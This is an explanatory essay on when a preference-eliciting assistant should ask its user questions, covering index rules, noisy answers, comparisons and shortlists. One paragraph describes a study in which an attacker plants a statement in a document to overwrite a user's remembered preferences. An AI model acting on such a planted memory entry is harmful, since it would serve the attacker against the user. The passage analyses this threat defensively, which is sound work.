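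An assistant has more reason to ask before an irreversible choice if its prior may be wrong. The model already treats every choice as final, so irreversibility doesn't change the answer if the prior is right. But a blind choice exposes the person to errors about low values, which the index rule could largely ignore. Suppose the canal flat is gone and the best flat she has seen is worth 42. The assistant expects 60 from booking the station flat blind and 59.2 from asking first, so it books. If the flat's bad outcome is really worth 10 instead of 40, booking blind is worth only 42, while asking first is still worth 59.2. Skipping the question gains 0.8 points if the prior is right and loses 17.2 if it is wrong in this way, so the assistant should ask if the chance of such an error is more than about 4%. The loss would be much smaller if she could cancel the lease cheaply.

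An assistant that must secure a minimum outcome for the person only has to ask about candidates that might fall short of it. If the person must not end up with a flat worth less than 50, the assistant has to ask about the station flat before booking it, because there is a 60% chance that it is worth 40. It could still book a flat without asking if that flat were certain to be worth between 55 and 65. An assistant that uses committing policies can follow this rule by holding in reserve only candidates that are certain to meet the minimum.

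## Correcting the rule for noisy answers

So far we have assumed that a person who says she would love the station flat is right. But she might underestimate how much the trains would bother her, or answer while distracted, so her answer is only evidence about the flat's value. A small change to the index rule accounts for this if the assistant asks about each candidate once, but no simple rule is exact if it can ask about the same candidate again.

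### Posterior means instead of values

Suppose the person's answer about the station flat has a 20% chance of being the opposite of the truth. She would love the flat with probability 0.4, so she gives a favourable answer with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. The first term, 0.32, is the probability that she would love the flat and says so. After a favourable answer, the probability that she would love the flat is therefore 0.32/0.44, or 73%, and the flat's posterior mean is 76.4. After an unfavourable answer, the posterior mean is 47.1.

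The flat is still worth either 90 or 40, but the assistant can't tell which. If it chooses the flat after a favourable answer, the person gets 76.4 on average, and the average is what the assistant wants to maximize. So the posterior mean can take the place of the prize in the box. Sato and Shirakawa (2024), in *Feasible Search Behavior*, point out that the problem is then mathematically equivalent to Weitzman's. The reservation value solves

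E[max(m − σ, 0)] = c

where m is the posterior mean, which the assistant learns only when the person answers. The index rule then works as before, with posterior means in place of known values. Hulko and Whitmeyer (2018), in *Information Provision in a Sequential Search Setting*, had already used this substitution to study sellers who decide how much a visit reveals, for example by offering test drives.

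The result still needs independent candidates and required inspection, and the assistant can ask about each candidate only once.

For the station flat, the equation is 0.44 × (76.4 − σ) = 2, so σ is 71.8, compared with 85 for exact answers. With the canal flat at 70, the question is still worth asking, but its value of information drops from 8 points to 2.8. If the person is right less than about 77% of the time, the question is not worth asking.

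### Why noise lowers the reservation value

Noise pulls posterior means towards the prior mean. The person may answer favourably because she would love the flat or because she is wrong about it, so the posterior mean after a favourable answer is 76.4 instead of the 90 it would be without noise. The variance of a candidate's value equals the variance of its posterior means plus the average variance that remains after an answer. A noisier answer leaves more uncertainty, so the posterior means vary less.

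Noise narrows the distribution of posterior means, which makes a mean well above the fallback less likely, so noise never raises σ. Sato and Shirakawa's bounds run from the prior mean minus the question cost, which is σ when answers are useless, to the value of σ when answers are exact. For the station flat, these bounds are 58 and 85.

Noisy answers hurt long shots the most. The houseboat, with a 1/10 chance of being worth 110 and otherwise worth 40, came ahead of the station flat when answers were exact. If 20% of answers are wrong, the person gives a favourable answer 26 times in 100, and 18 of those 26 answers are mistaken. Even after a favourable answer, the houseboat's posterior mean is only 61.5, which is less than the canal flat's 70. Its σ falls to 53.8, so the assistant should now ask about the station flat first and never ask about the houseboat.

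If the assistant can also choose an option without asking about it, noise narrows, from both ends, the range of fallback values for which a question is worthwhile. For the station flat, the range is 43.3 to 85 with exact answers and 50.7 to 71.8 with 20% errors. A single answer also no longer guarantees a minimum outcome, because even after a favourable one, there is a 27% chance that the flat is worth 40.

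### An example with normal distributions

Suppose a candidate's value has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a question costs 0.1. The person's answer is the true value plus a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation s. After an answer a, the posterior mean is

m = a / (1 + s²).

If s is 1, the answer and the prior are equally informative, so the assistant moves halfway from 0 to the answer. Before she answers, m is itself normal with mean 0 and standard deviation d = 1/√(1 + s²). The reservation value is σ = dz, where z solves

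d × [φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z))] = c

and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The table gives the results for four noise levels, along with the value of information if the assistant already has a fallback worth 0.6.

| Standard deviation of the error | Weight on the answer | Standard deviation of posterior means | Reservation value | Value of information, fallback 0.6 |
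|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.169 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.134 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.078 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.019 |

If answers are exact, σ is 0.90 and asking gains 0.169 for a cost of 0.1, so the assistant should ask. If answers have an error of standard deviation 1, σ falls to 0.50, which is below the fallback, so the assistant should take the fallback without asking.

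The table also shows that noise affects the order of questions. If two candidates have the same prior and cost, the assistant should ask first about the one the person can judge more reliably.

### Mistaking answers for values

Suppose the assistant knows the prior but treats every answer as exact. With an error of standard deviation 1 again and many similar candidates, it calculates a σ of 0.90 and stops at the first answer of at least 0.90. It should stop when the posterior mean reaches 0.50, which requires an answer of at least 1.00.

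The two thresholds are close because the assistant makes two mistakes that nearly cancel. It overestimates both the candidate it has found, which alone would make it stop too early, and what further questions could find, which alone would make it stop too late. With an endless supply of candidates, the person loses only about 0.002 per search. However, the assistant expects its chosen candidates to be worth 1.76 on average, when they are worth 0.88.

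The errors cancel only if the candidates have the same prior and the same noise. Suppose the person rates one candidate 1.2 with an error of standard deviation 1, and another 0.9 with an error of standard deviation 0.5. The posterior means are 0.60 and 0.72, so the candidate with the lower rating is the better choice.

An assistant can also make the mistake of building its prior from past answers, such as a database of ratings. Raw answers have a standard deviation of 1.41 because they contain errors as well as values. If the assistant treats this as the spread of the values, it keeps asking until an answer reaches 1.53. It is then acting as if the question cost were half what it is, because each extra point in an answer is worth only half a point of value. It asks 7.2 questions on average instead of the optimal 4.2, and the person gets 0.41 after costs instead of 0.50.

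The error from taking answers at face value doesn't cancel out when a new option is compared with a fallback of known value. Suppose the person could stay in her current flat, which the assistant knows to be worth 0.6. An assistant that takes answers at face value asks about a new flat, although the question isn't worth asking, and then recommends the new flat after any answer above 0.6. It should recommend the new flat only after an answer above 1.2. In the 14% of cases where the answer falls between 0.6 and 1.2, it moves her to a flat that is worth 0.44 on average. Overall, she ends up 0.044 worse off than if the assistant had asked nothing. About half of this loss comes from asking the needless question and half from misreading the answer.

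### Asking about the same candidate again

A second answer can correct the first if the person's errors are independent. Suppose she is right about the station flat 75% of the time. A single question gains 1.5 points and costs 2, so both the index rule and the one-step rule would book the canal flat at 70.

But the assistant could ask a second time whenever the first answer is favourable. One favourable answer gives a posterior mean of 73.3, and a second raises it to 82.9. If the second answer is unfavourable, the mean returns to 60 and the assistant books the canal flat. This plan yields about 70.5 after costs, so the first question is worth asking after all. The single-question calculation left out the value of checking a favourable answer.

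The second question is a form of optional inspection, because the assistant could also book the station flat after one favourable answer. As before, a single number for the flat is then not enough to determine what the assistant should do. For example, if the canal flat were worth 50, the station flat would still be the better choice after an unfavourable second answer, so the second question would gain nothing. The earlier proof that the index rule is optimal fails here because it assumed that each candidate had only one possible next step.

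If the assistant had to finish all its questions about a candidate before choosing it, an index rule would still work. Zhang (2026) proves this in *Nested Search* for any number of stages. Each stage has a new index, which depends on what the searcher has learned so far.

Aouad, Ji and Shaposhnik (2025), in *The Pandora's Box Problem with Sequential Inspections*, study an intermediate case in which the searcher can open a box partially for a small fee to see a clue, or open it fully to see the prize. The searcher can skip the partial step but must open a box fully before choosing it. One of their examples is a company that can interview applicants online before inviting some to visit.

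For the flat, suppose a quick question costs 0.5 and gets the right answer 80% of the time, while a viewing costs 6 and settles the matter. Each possible step has its own threshold:

- Viewing the station flat straight away has a threshold of 75.
- Asking the quick question, with the option of a viewing afterwards, has a threshold of 80.2.
- After a favourable answer, viewing has a threshold of 81.8.
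- After an unfavourable answer, viewing has a threshold of 48.

Aouad and colleagues prove that the searcher should stop exactly when the best prize found is at least as high as every remaining threshold. The stopping rule still holds because the threshold for a quick question already includes the value of a possible follow-up. They also prove that if a full opening has the highest threshold, the searcher should do it next.

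We can use these results to decide when to ask a second question about one candidate before a first question about another. Suppose another flat is just like the station flat. After a favourable answer about the station flat, viewing it (threshold 81.8) comes before asking the quick question about the other flat (80.2). After an unfavourable answer, the viewing threshold is 48, below the canal flat's 70, so the assistant drops the station flat and asks about the other one. The pattern is to follow up promising candidates at once and leave the others until last or drop them. Aouad and colleagues show that this is optimal when the candidates are identical, each is either a hit or worthless, and clues are either good or bad.

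The step with the highest threshold isn't always the best next step. If the best known flat were worth less than about 54, the person should view the station flat without answering the quick question first, even though the quick question has the higher threshold. Finding the best plan is NP-hard in general, but in simulations with artificial data, following the thresholds gave the best action in more than 92% of situations on average. An assistant can also decide in advance which candidates should get a quick question first, and then follow the thresholds. The best plan of this kind achieves at least 63% of the optimum.

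An assistant that can recommend a candidate at any point has no such guarantee, but it can still compare the immediate gains. In the normal example, suppose the fallback is worth 0.6 and the person's first answer about a candidate is 1.2. The candidate's posterior mean is then also 0.6, so it ties with the fallback. A second question about it gains 0.163, well above the cost of 0.1, while a first question about a new candidate gains only 0.078. If the first answer had been 0, asking again would gain just 0.01. Repeated questions are most useful when the choice is close. Routinely asking about every candidate twice is wasteful because it doubles the cost and lowers σ from 0.50 to 0.29.

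### Choosing between two actions

The comparison is simpler when there are only two possible actions and every mistake is equally bad. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) analyses an assistant that remembers a user's preferences and finds a statement that contradicts them. The statement may reflect a real change of mind, or an attacker may have planted it in a document. The assistant must accept or reject it, but can ask the user first. The user's answer is wrong with probability ε (epsilon), whether the change of mind is real or the statement was planted. Asking costs κ (kappa), and a mistake costs 1.

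An assistant that always asks and follows the answer has an expected loss of κ + ε. If it decides on its own, its expected loss is the probability that its best guess is wrong, so it should ask whenever that probability is above κ + ε. Suppose the user answers wrongly 20% of the time (ε = 0.20) and asking adds a loss of κ = 0.05. An assistant that is 60% sure should ask, because its 0.40 chance of being wrong is above 0.25. An assistant that is 85% sure should decide on its own, even if asking added no loss, because its guess is more reliable than the user's answer.

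Hossain and colleagues suggest that combining the answer with the assistant's own belief could reduce the error further, but it can't if both kinds of wrong answer are equally likely, as they assume. Whenever the question is worth asking, the answer is more reliable than the belief, so the assistant would follow the answer anyway. Combining the two matters when one mistake loses more points than the other. Wrongly booking the station flat loses 30 points and wrongly passing it up loses 20, so the assistant has to calculate posterior means.

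### How consistent people's answers are

Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that their result assumes an error rate and doesn't show how accurate real answers are. Asking people the same question twice can help estimate the error. If the errors in ratings are independent and of equal size, the correlation between the two answers equals the weight to give a single answer. This weight is 0.5 in the normal example with an error of standard deviation 1.

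Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, report 1,444 cases in which members of the film site MovieLens rated the same film twice, a median of three years apart. The two ratings correlated at 0.86 and were identical 49% of the time on a ten-step scale. A weight of 0.86 would put the reservation value in the normal example at 0.80, not far below the 0.90 for exact answers. However, the correlation pools ratings from 615 people, so it partly reflects that some people consistently rate films higher than others do. These members had also seen the films, whereas a person reading about a flat has to predict whether she will like it.

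Members in the study also predicted how they would rate films they had not seen, and 551 of these predictions could be compared with later ratings. The correlation was 0.69, and the average error was 0.61 stars. Films that members expected to give five stars received 4.5 on average, so even here an assistant should discount the highest answers a little.

In the test closest to the assistant's situation, Chen and colleagues added the guess to the information a recommender system already had, which reduced the mean squared error of its predictions by 26%. By comparison, one answer in the normal example removes half of the prior variance. Some of the error left in the film data comes from random variation in the later ratings, which no question could remove. The results cover only films that members later watched and rated, although the guesses remained about as accurate when the researchers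 reweighted the data to correct for this.

Other studies find more inconsistency. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot replies and repeated the task three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 74% when they had first called one reply much better and 59% when they had first called it slightly better.

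If each of two independent answers is right with probability a, they agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². Agreement of 68% therefore corresponds to an accuracy of 80%, as in the first station flat example. But with so few comparisons, the true rate of agreement could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower, so the accuracy could be above or below 77%, the point at which asking about the station flat stops being worthwhile.

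Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked a much larger sample, 404 people, which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They repeated six of the comparisons twice in each of three to five sessions. Participants changed their answers about 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, had 2,058 Americans answer 88 questions a second time after about two weeks or more. The average match between the first and second answers across 17 tasks was 82%. The questions included 40 decisions about whether to buy a product at a given price, but most of the tasks tested biases in judgement, so the average isn't an error rate for preferences.

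Inconsistent answers don't necessarily mean that people lack stable preferences. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) compares people's choices with the values they state. Once the analysis allows for noise, 80 to 90% of the experiments are consistent with stable preferences. The test is lenient, because its weakest assumptions allow almost any combination of choices and valuations. Some individual answers differ widely. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a person who scored the same chatbot reply 87 once and 54 another time. The researchers picked such cases for their inconsistency, so the cases don't show how common it is.

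No single error rate fits all of these results. An assistant would have to estimate the noise for its own kind of question and expect more noise when two candidates are close.

### Errors that repetition does not remove

Repeating a question helps only if the errors differ from one answer to the next. Chen and colleagues separate two reasons a rating may differ from how much a person really likes a film. One is noise from the occasion, such as her mood that evening. The other is how generously she rates, which stays the same from film to film.

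People use rating scales very differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators scored aesthetic quality from 1 to 5. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of scores at either extreme ranged from 10% to 81%. An assistant that treats a 4 from each of them as the same value will be wrong about many of them, even if it asks repeatedly.

Suppose that in the normal example the person's answers also contain a constant shift, unknown to the assistant, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The total error then has a standard deviation of 1.12 for one answer and 0.59 for the average of ten, and no amount of repetition can bring it below 0.5. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) reports the same effect for a language model that rated research papers. Averaging up to five ratings reduced the random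 noise but hardly improved the model's accept-or-reject decisions at a fixed cutoff, because its scores stayed in the wrong part of the scale.

A constant shift in a person's ratings doesn't affect comparisons between two of them, since it changes both equally, but it does distort comparisons with something on a different scale, such as a prior based on other people's ratings or a fallback valued by its price. How widely she spreads her scores matters even when the assistant compares two of her own ratings. If she gives nearly everything a 1 or a 5, the assistant will overestimate how much better one flat is than another and ask more questions than the improvement justifies.

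To correct for this, the assistant needs other information about how she uses the scale. It can use her past ratings to judge whether she rates generously, and it can test for a shift directly by asking about a flat whose value to her it already knows. Asking about the known flat may be more useful than asking about the station flat a third time, even if she could never choose the known flat.

A real change of mind is another reason not to average answers. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants came to rely on fewer of the patients' characteristics over the sessions, while others varied without a clear pattern. If the person has decided since Monday that she can live with the trains, the assistant should use her latest answer, because averaging it with Monday's would undervalue the station flat.

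## Using comparisons instead of ratings

Instead of asking a person for a rating, an assistant can ask something simpler. It can ask which of two candidates she prefers (a comparison question) or whether a candidate's value exceeds a stated level (a threshold question). Unlike opening one of Pandora's boxes, neither question reveals a number, but either can be worth as much as a rating, and a comparison is sometimes worth more.

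### Comparing a candidate with the fallback

Suppose the assistant has a fallback of known value b and will ask one last question, about a candidate of unknown value v. It could ask whether she would rather have the candidate than the fallback, which is a threshold question at level b. If she says yes, the assistant chooses the candidate, and if she says no, it keeps the fallback. As long as she makes no mistakes, she gets the better of the two, exactly as she would if she had given the assistant a number. The comparison therefore has the same value of information as an exact rating:

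E[max(v − b, 0)]

A rating would also show how much better or worse the candidate is than the fallback, but that difference doesn't affect the choice if no more questions follow. Suppose the candidate's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the fallback is worth 0.5. She prefers the candidate half the time, and it is then worth 0.75 on average, so the expected gain is 0.5 × (0.75 − 0.5) = 0.125. The formula for ratings gives the same result, (1 − 0.5)²/2.

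Ratings and comparisons differ when the assistant might ask another question. If she rates the candidate 0.8, the best known value is 0.8. If she only says yes, the candidate could be worth anything from 0.5 to 1. Its posterior mean of 0.75 is enough for the assistant to choose an option, but not to decide whether to ask again.

Suppose there is a second candidate with the same prior, and each question costs 0.035. An assistant that treats the first candidate as worth exactly 0.75 calculates that the expected improvement from the second is (1 − 0.75)²/2, or about 0.031, so it stops. But the first candidate may be worth only 0.5, so the stopping test has to use the whole distribution of the best candidate's value. Under that distribution, the expected gain from asking her to compare the two candidates is about 0.042, so the question is worth asking.

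As in Alice's case, the assistant can safely stop if even complete knowledge would be worth less than the cost of one question. Here, complete knowledge would also be worth 0.042, so if each question costs 0.08, the assistant should stop after the first yes.

### Choosing the level to ask about

For the last question, the best level to compare an option against is the fallback's value. An example from Baarslag and Kaisers shows how much value can be lost by using another level. A program trades energy with a neighbour on a household's behalf. It can propose deal x, whose value it knows, or deal y, whose value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1. It can also ask the household whether y is worth more than 0.75.

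Suppose the neighbour would accept either deal and x is worth 0.7. Without asking, the program proposes y, which is worth 0.75 on average. If it asks whether y is worth more than 0.75 and the answer is no, y is worth only 0.625 on average, so the program switches to x. Asking this question gains 0.0375 on average. Asking whether y is worth more than 0.7 would gain 0.04, as much as an exact rating would. If x is worth only 0.6, asking about 0.75 gains nothing, because y remains the better choice even after a no, but asking whether y is worth more than 0.6 would still gain 0.01.

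Baarslag and Kaisers let their program choose among nine levels, from 0.1 to 0.9, for each possible deal. *Optimal Value of Information Based Elicitation During Negotiation* (Mohammad and Nakadai, 2019) removed this restriction and worked out which deal and level give the highest value of information. The calculation is easy if the program starts with a uniform prior for each deal. Each yes or no answer then cuts off part of the range and leaves the rest uniform, and a short formula gives the best level for the next question.

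Mohammad and Nakadai, like Baarslag and Kaisers, object to Baarslag and Gerding's reliance on exact answers, which they call deep elicitation. A program can obtain an exact value without asking the user for a number, but only by asking a series of simpler questions. For example, it would need four yes-or-no questions, each halving the range, to narrow a value between 0 and 1 to a range of width 1/16. Many of these answers would be useless, since the program can drop a deal as soon as it knows that another one is better.

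The objection is strong only if giving a number takes more effort than answering yes or no. If a person can give an exact value just as easily, the assistant should ask for it, because it can then work out the answer to any threshold question.

Baarslag and Kaisers tested their program in three simulated negotiations, with up to ten offers in each. At every question cost, it did better than programs that always asked the question with the most uncertain answer. Many uncertain answers were of little use because they concerned deals that the other side would probably reject. The program also did significantly better than asking nothing when a question cost less than 6% of the highest possible value.

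Mohammad and Nakadai tested their program on ten negotiations with 11 to 1,001 possible deals, at question costs from 0 to 0.1. It earned more than the program based on Pandora's box, and the difference was statistically significant except at costs below 0.01. Its advantage over a program with a fixed list of levels was small and significant only at costs below 0.035. It also took much longer to choose its questions than the Pandora program, which needs only one number per deal.

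Both studies used answers from simulated users with fixed values. The results support asking only for the information a decision requires, but they don't show whether people find threshold questions easier or how often people answer them incorrectly.

### Two candidates for one fee

Asking the person to compare two new candidates can work better than asking threshold questions or requesting ratings. Suppose the assistant has a fallback worth 0.5 and two independent candidates, each with a value uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Each question costs 0.08, and the person answers without error.

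With exact ratings, both candidates have a reservation value of 0.6, so the assistant asks about the second only if the first is worth less than 0.6. Letting the assistant choose a candidate without asking about it makes no difference here, because the fallback is worth more than 0.4, the backup value of both candidates.

With threshold questions, the assistant can ask whether the first candidate beats the fallback, and ask about the second only if the answer is no. Or it can ask which of the two candidates the person prefers and choose that one without checking it against the fallback.

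| Plan | Average value of the choice | Average number of questions | Result after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Exact ratings, index rule | 0.698 | 1.6 | 0.570 |
| Compare each candidate with the fallback as needed | 0.6875 | 1.5 | 0.5675 |
| Compare the two candidates and take the winner | 0.667 | 1 | 0.587 |

Threshold questions do almost as well as ratings. Setting the first threshold at 0.545 instead of 0.5 raises the assistant's expected value slightly, from 0.5675 to 0.5685. Moving on to the second candidate has an expected value of 0.625 minus the cost of 0.08, or 0.545, so a first candidate worth 0.52 is not good enough to end the search even though it beats the fallback.

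The single comparison leads to the worst choices of the three ways of asking, but it gives the best net result because it needs only one question. The better of two such candidates is worth 2/3 on average, and subtracting 0.08 for the question leaves about 0.587. The winner could still be worth less than the fallback, but complete knowledge would add only 0.042, which is less than the 0.08 subtracted for another question, so the assistant should stop.

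The proof that no strategy can earn more than the average of the largest capped value, 0.570 here, doesn't apply to this result. It assumes a separate fee for each candidate, whereas a comparison gives information about two candidates for one fee. The model's accounting therefore fails even when answers contain no noise. The comparison also makes the two values dependent, since a low value for the winner means an even lower value for the loser.

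Asking for a comparison beats the index rule as long as it costs her less than 0.097, about 21% more than a rating. If most of the effort goes into reading about each flat, a comparison might cost twice as much as a rating, and the result would drop to 0.507. If she has already read about both flats, comparing them may be easier than rating either one.

The value of a comparison also depends on the fallback. If the fallback were worth 0.7, comparing the new candidates would change nothing on its own, because even the winner is worth only 0.667 on average. Comparing one of them with the fallback would raise the average value of the choice by 0.045. The one-step rule would therefore assign no value to comparing the new candidates, although then comparing the winner with the fallback would raise the average value of the choice to 0.781.

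### Shortlists that double as questions

With more candidates, the assistant has to decide which ones to ask the person to compare. *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) relates this decision to choosing a good shortlist.

An assistant can recommend a small set of candidates as a shortlist, from which the person takes her favourite. Or it can ask which one she likes best and then recommend the candidate with the highest posterior mean, which may be outside the set. Viappiani and Boutilier prove that, when answers are exact, the best shortlist of a given size is also the best question of that size, even though a good shortlist should contain something she will like and a good question should reveal a lot about her preferences.

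The proof compares the two uses:

1. Take any set used as a question. For each possible answer, note which candidate the assistant would then recommend. These candidates form a new set, which is no larger than the first.
2. Give her the new set as a shortlist. Her favourite from it is at least as good as the candidate the assistant would have picked using her answer. The new shortlist is therefore worth at least as much as the original question.
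3. Any set is worth at least as much as a question as it is as a shortlist, because the assistant can always recommend the candidate she named.

Therefore, no question can be worth more than the best shortlist, and asking the person to choose from that shortlist achieves this maximum value.

In the two-candidate example, a shortlist of both new candidates is worth 2/3. A shortlist of one new candidate and a fallback worth b is worth (1 + b²)/2. The two are equal when b is about 0.577. An assistant with one question left should ask the person to compare the two new candidates if b is below this value, and to compare one of them with the fallback if b is above it.

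A good shortlist can leave out the candidates with the highest expected values. Viappiani and Boutilier give an example with four laptops and a buyer who is equally likely to be a video editor, who cares only about speed, or a travelling executive, who cares only about battery life. Two of the laptops score 0.5 on one feature and 0.6 on the other. The other two score 1 on one feature and 0.05 on the other.

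The moderate laptops each have an expected value of 0.55, compared with 0.525 for the extreme ones. But a shortlist of the two moderate laptops is worth only 0.6, while a shortlist of the two extreme ones is worth 1, because either kind of buyer finds a perfect laptop on it. All pairs are equally good questions here, since the buyer's choice from any pair reveals which kind of buyer they are. The best shortlist is always one of the best questions, but some of the best questions, like the moderate pair, are poor shortlists.

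The result is useful in practice because the value of a shortlist is easier to calculate than the value of a question. The assistant does not have to work out a new recommendation after every answer. *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2011) reports a test with 506 options in which an exact search took two weeks to find the best question and two days to find the best shortlist. Approximate methods took less than a second.

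The person can also end the process herself by taking something from the list. If she would have read a shortlist anyway, her choice gives the assistant information for little extra effort. When her answers are exact, the assistant also doesn't need to invent flats to ask her about, because no question about an imaginary flat is worth more than the best question about real ones.

These results compare single questions and assume that sets of the same size cost the same. They also depend on the kind of mistakes people make. Under constant noise, a person picks each option other than her favourite with the same small probability. The equivalence still holds, but for the best set of up to a given size, which may be smaller than the limit because each added option creates another chance of a mistake. If mistakes are more likely between similar options, the best shortlist is only approximately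 the best question.

### Mistakes between similar candidates

The usual way to model such mistakes is the logistic choice model, also known for pairs as the Bradley–Terry model. The probability that a person picks A over B depends on the difference between their values:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(v_A − v_B)))

If the values are equal, the probability is 50%. The number γ (gamma) determines how quickly her choices become reliable as the difference grows. When γ is very large, she almost never makes a mistake.

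The table applies the model to pairs of flats, with γ = 0.1 per point of value. The expected loss is the probability of a mistake multiplied by the difference in value. The last column gives the improvement over picking one of the two flats at random.

| Difference in value | Probability of a mistake | Expected loss | Gain over a random pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 45% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 10 points | 27% | 2.7 | 2.3 |
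| 12.8 points | 22% | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| 30 points | 5% | 1.4 | 13.6 |
| 50 points | 0.7% | 0.3 | 24.7 |

Her answer is least reliable when the flats are nearly equal, but a mistake then loses her very little. When one flat is much better, a mistake would lose her a lot, but she rarely makes one. The expected loss is greatest between these extremes. Viappiani and Boutilier show that it peaks at about 0.279/γ, when the flats differ in value by about 1.279/γ. With γ = 0.1, mistakes in choosing between two flats therefore lose her at most 2.8 points on average, whatever the flats are.

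An answer about a near tie is also of little use, as the last column shows. Suppose the assistant knows how much two flats differ in value but not which is better, and asking a question deducts 2 points. Asking for the comparison is worthwhile only if the flats differ by more than about 9 points.

This is consistent with the earlier finding that a second question is most useful when the choice is close, because there the candidates were close in the assistant's estimates. Two flats can have the same posterior mean even though their true values are 50 points apart, and then a comparison is very useful. If the assistant is sure that they differ by only 2 points, it should pick either one without asking.

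Viappiani and Boutilier use the limit on expected loss to show that, under the logistic model, the best pair to recommend is worth at most 0.279/γ less than the best pair to ask about. For three options, the limit rises to about 0.463/γ. These limits are small when answers are fairly reliable and larger when answers are unreliable.

In one of their examples, with five candidates valued between 0 and 1, the same pair was both the best shortlist and the best question when γ was 10. When γ was 1, which made answers close to random, they were different pairs. The best question had a value of information of 0.020, while the best shortlist, used as a question, had only 0.005. The loss of 0.015 is far below the limit of 0.279, but it is three quarters of what the assistant could have gained. At a question cost of 0.01, the best question would be worth asking, but the best shortlist would not be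 worth using as a question.

### The missing scale

Comparisons alone don't put the value of information on the same scale as the question cost, so the assistant can't subtract one from the other. If a person accurately reports that she prefers the station flat to the canal flat, the difference could be 2 points or 50. Even a complete ranking of twenty flats would not show whether the best is worth much more than the second best.

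Mistakes provide a little more information. Under the logistic model, someone who picks the station flat over the canal flat 73% of the time values it 1/γ more. But this measures the difference in units of her own inconsistency. If every difference in value were twice as large and γ were half as large, all her choice probabilities would stay the same. Goldberger and Rudi (2026) also note in *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons* that comparisons depend only on differences, so adding the same amount to every value doesn't affect them. This doesn't matter if the fallback is one of the options she compares. Not knowing the size of the differences is a more serious problem, because a question costing 2 points may be worth asking one person but not another who gives the same answers.

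The same problem affects a prior based on other people's comparisons. Suppose half of an assistant's previous users chose a flat near a station over one by a canal, and the other half chose the canal. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that one comparison per person can't distinguish a population of indifferent people from one that is evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Asking a new user which flat she prefers would be very useful if the population is split, but there is no reason to ask if everyone is indifferent. Under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons from each person are enough to tell such populations apart.

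One way to set the scale is to include money in the comparison. The assistant could ask whether she would still prefer the station flat if its rent were 50 euros higher. She still answers only yes or no, and a few answers show roughly how much the difference between the flats is worth to her in euros. If the assistant also knows what she would pay to avoid a question, it can subtract one amount from the other.

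In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), people ranked language-model responses and stated what they would pay to get the better one instead of the worse one. They did not actually pay, but the paper cites evidence from experimental economics that stated and real payments usually don't differ much.

*Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) analyses a related measure, the payment someone would accept to switch from the option she chose to the other one. In its model, this payment reflects the difference in value she expects given what she has understood so far. If she would switch flats for very little, the flats may be equally good, or she may hardly have looked at the details, in which case more information could still be valuable. The measure can also mislead if the value of an extra euro to her depends on her wealth.

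**Gambles.** Mohammad and Nakadai explain that their threshold question is equivalent to a standard gamble, a method long used in medicine. The assistant sets the worst possible outcome at 0 and the best at 1. To find out whether a flat is worth more than 0.7, it asks whether she would rather have that flat for certain or take a gamble with a 70% chance of the best flat and a 30% chance of the worst. This puts all flats on one scale, but the assistant must still find out the cost of a question on that scale. Her answers also depend on how she feels about taking risks, and few people are used to choosing a home this way.

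Since most questions mainly take time, the assistant could also ask how many more minutes she would spend searching to get the better of two flats. How long she takes to answer a comparison may be another clue, because *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports that response time can indicate how strong a preference is. The assistant would have to learn what counts as a quick answer for her, and even then it would learn only which differences were large, not how many points they were worth.

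*Automated Negotiation with Gaussian Process-based Utility Models* (Leahu, Kaisers and Baarslag, 2019) uses a candidate's rank as its value, so that among ten options the worst counts as 1 and the best as 10. Each question reduces the final result by a fixed percentage instead of a fixed amount, which avoids the subtraction. The program looks one question ahead and asks only if the expected improvement is greater than this reduction. It also accepts "no preference" as an answer.

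In simulated negotiations over ten options, the program asked an average of about ten questions when questions were free and about two when each one reduced the result by 3%. With these reductions included, the average result fell from 7.66 to 6.54. Choosing questions at random gave 4.80 at best. The simulated user always answered according to a fixed ranking.

Using ranks makes the calculation possible, but it means treating every step in the ranking as worth the same. Ranks also depend on which other options are on the list. With only two flats on the list, the better one counts as 2 and the other as 1, so the better one seems twice as good. If the assistant adds ten terrible flats, the same two count as 12 and 11, and the better one seems only 9% better. Questions about these two flats would then look much less useful, although neither flat has changed.

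### Stopping at a tolerable loss

An assistant can also stop asking once it is sure enough of its recommendation, without setting a cost per question. Goldberger and Rudi's program, for example, compares options until the probability of naming the wrong top group is below a set limit. One application is ranking language models by asking many people which of two responses is better.

This rule needs no scale for the cost, but it asks the most questions when options are nearly tied. In this kind of problem, the number of comparisons needed to separate two options grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference between them, so halving the difference requires about four times as many. If the second-best flat is almost as good as the best, the assistant would ask many questions to avoid choosing a flat that is only slightly worse.

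Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026), in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, allow for this by letting the user say how much loss she can accept. In their method, ALEC, the user states how many times better one option is than another, as in the analytic hierarchy process, a widely used method for structuring decisions. These answers put the options on a ratio scale, so the program can express a possible loss as a percentage of the best option's value.

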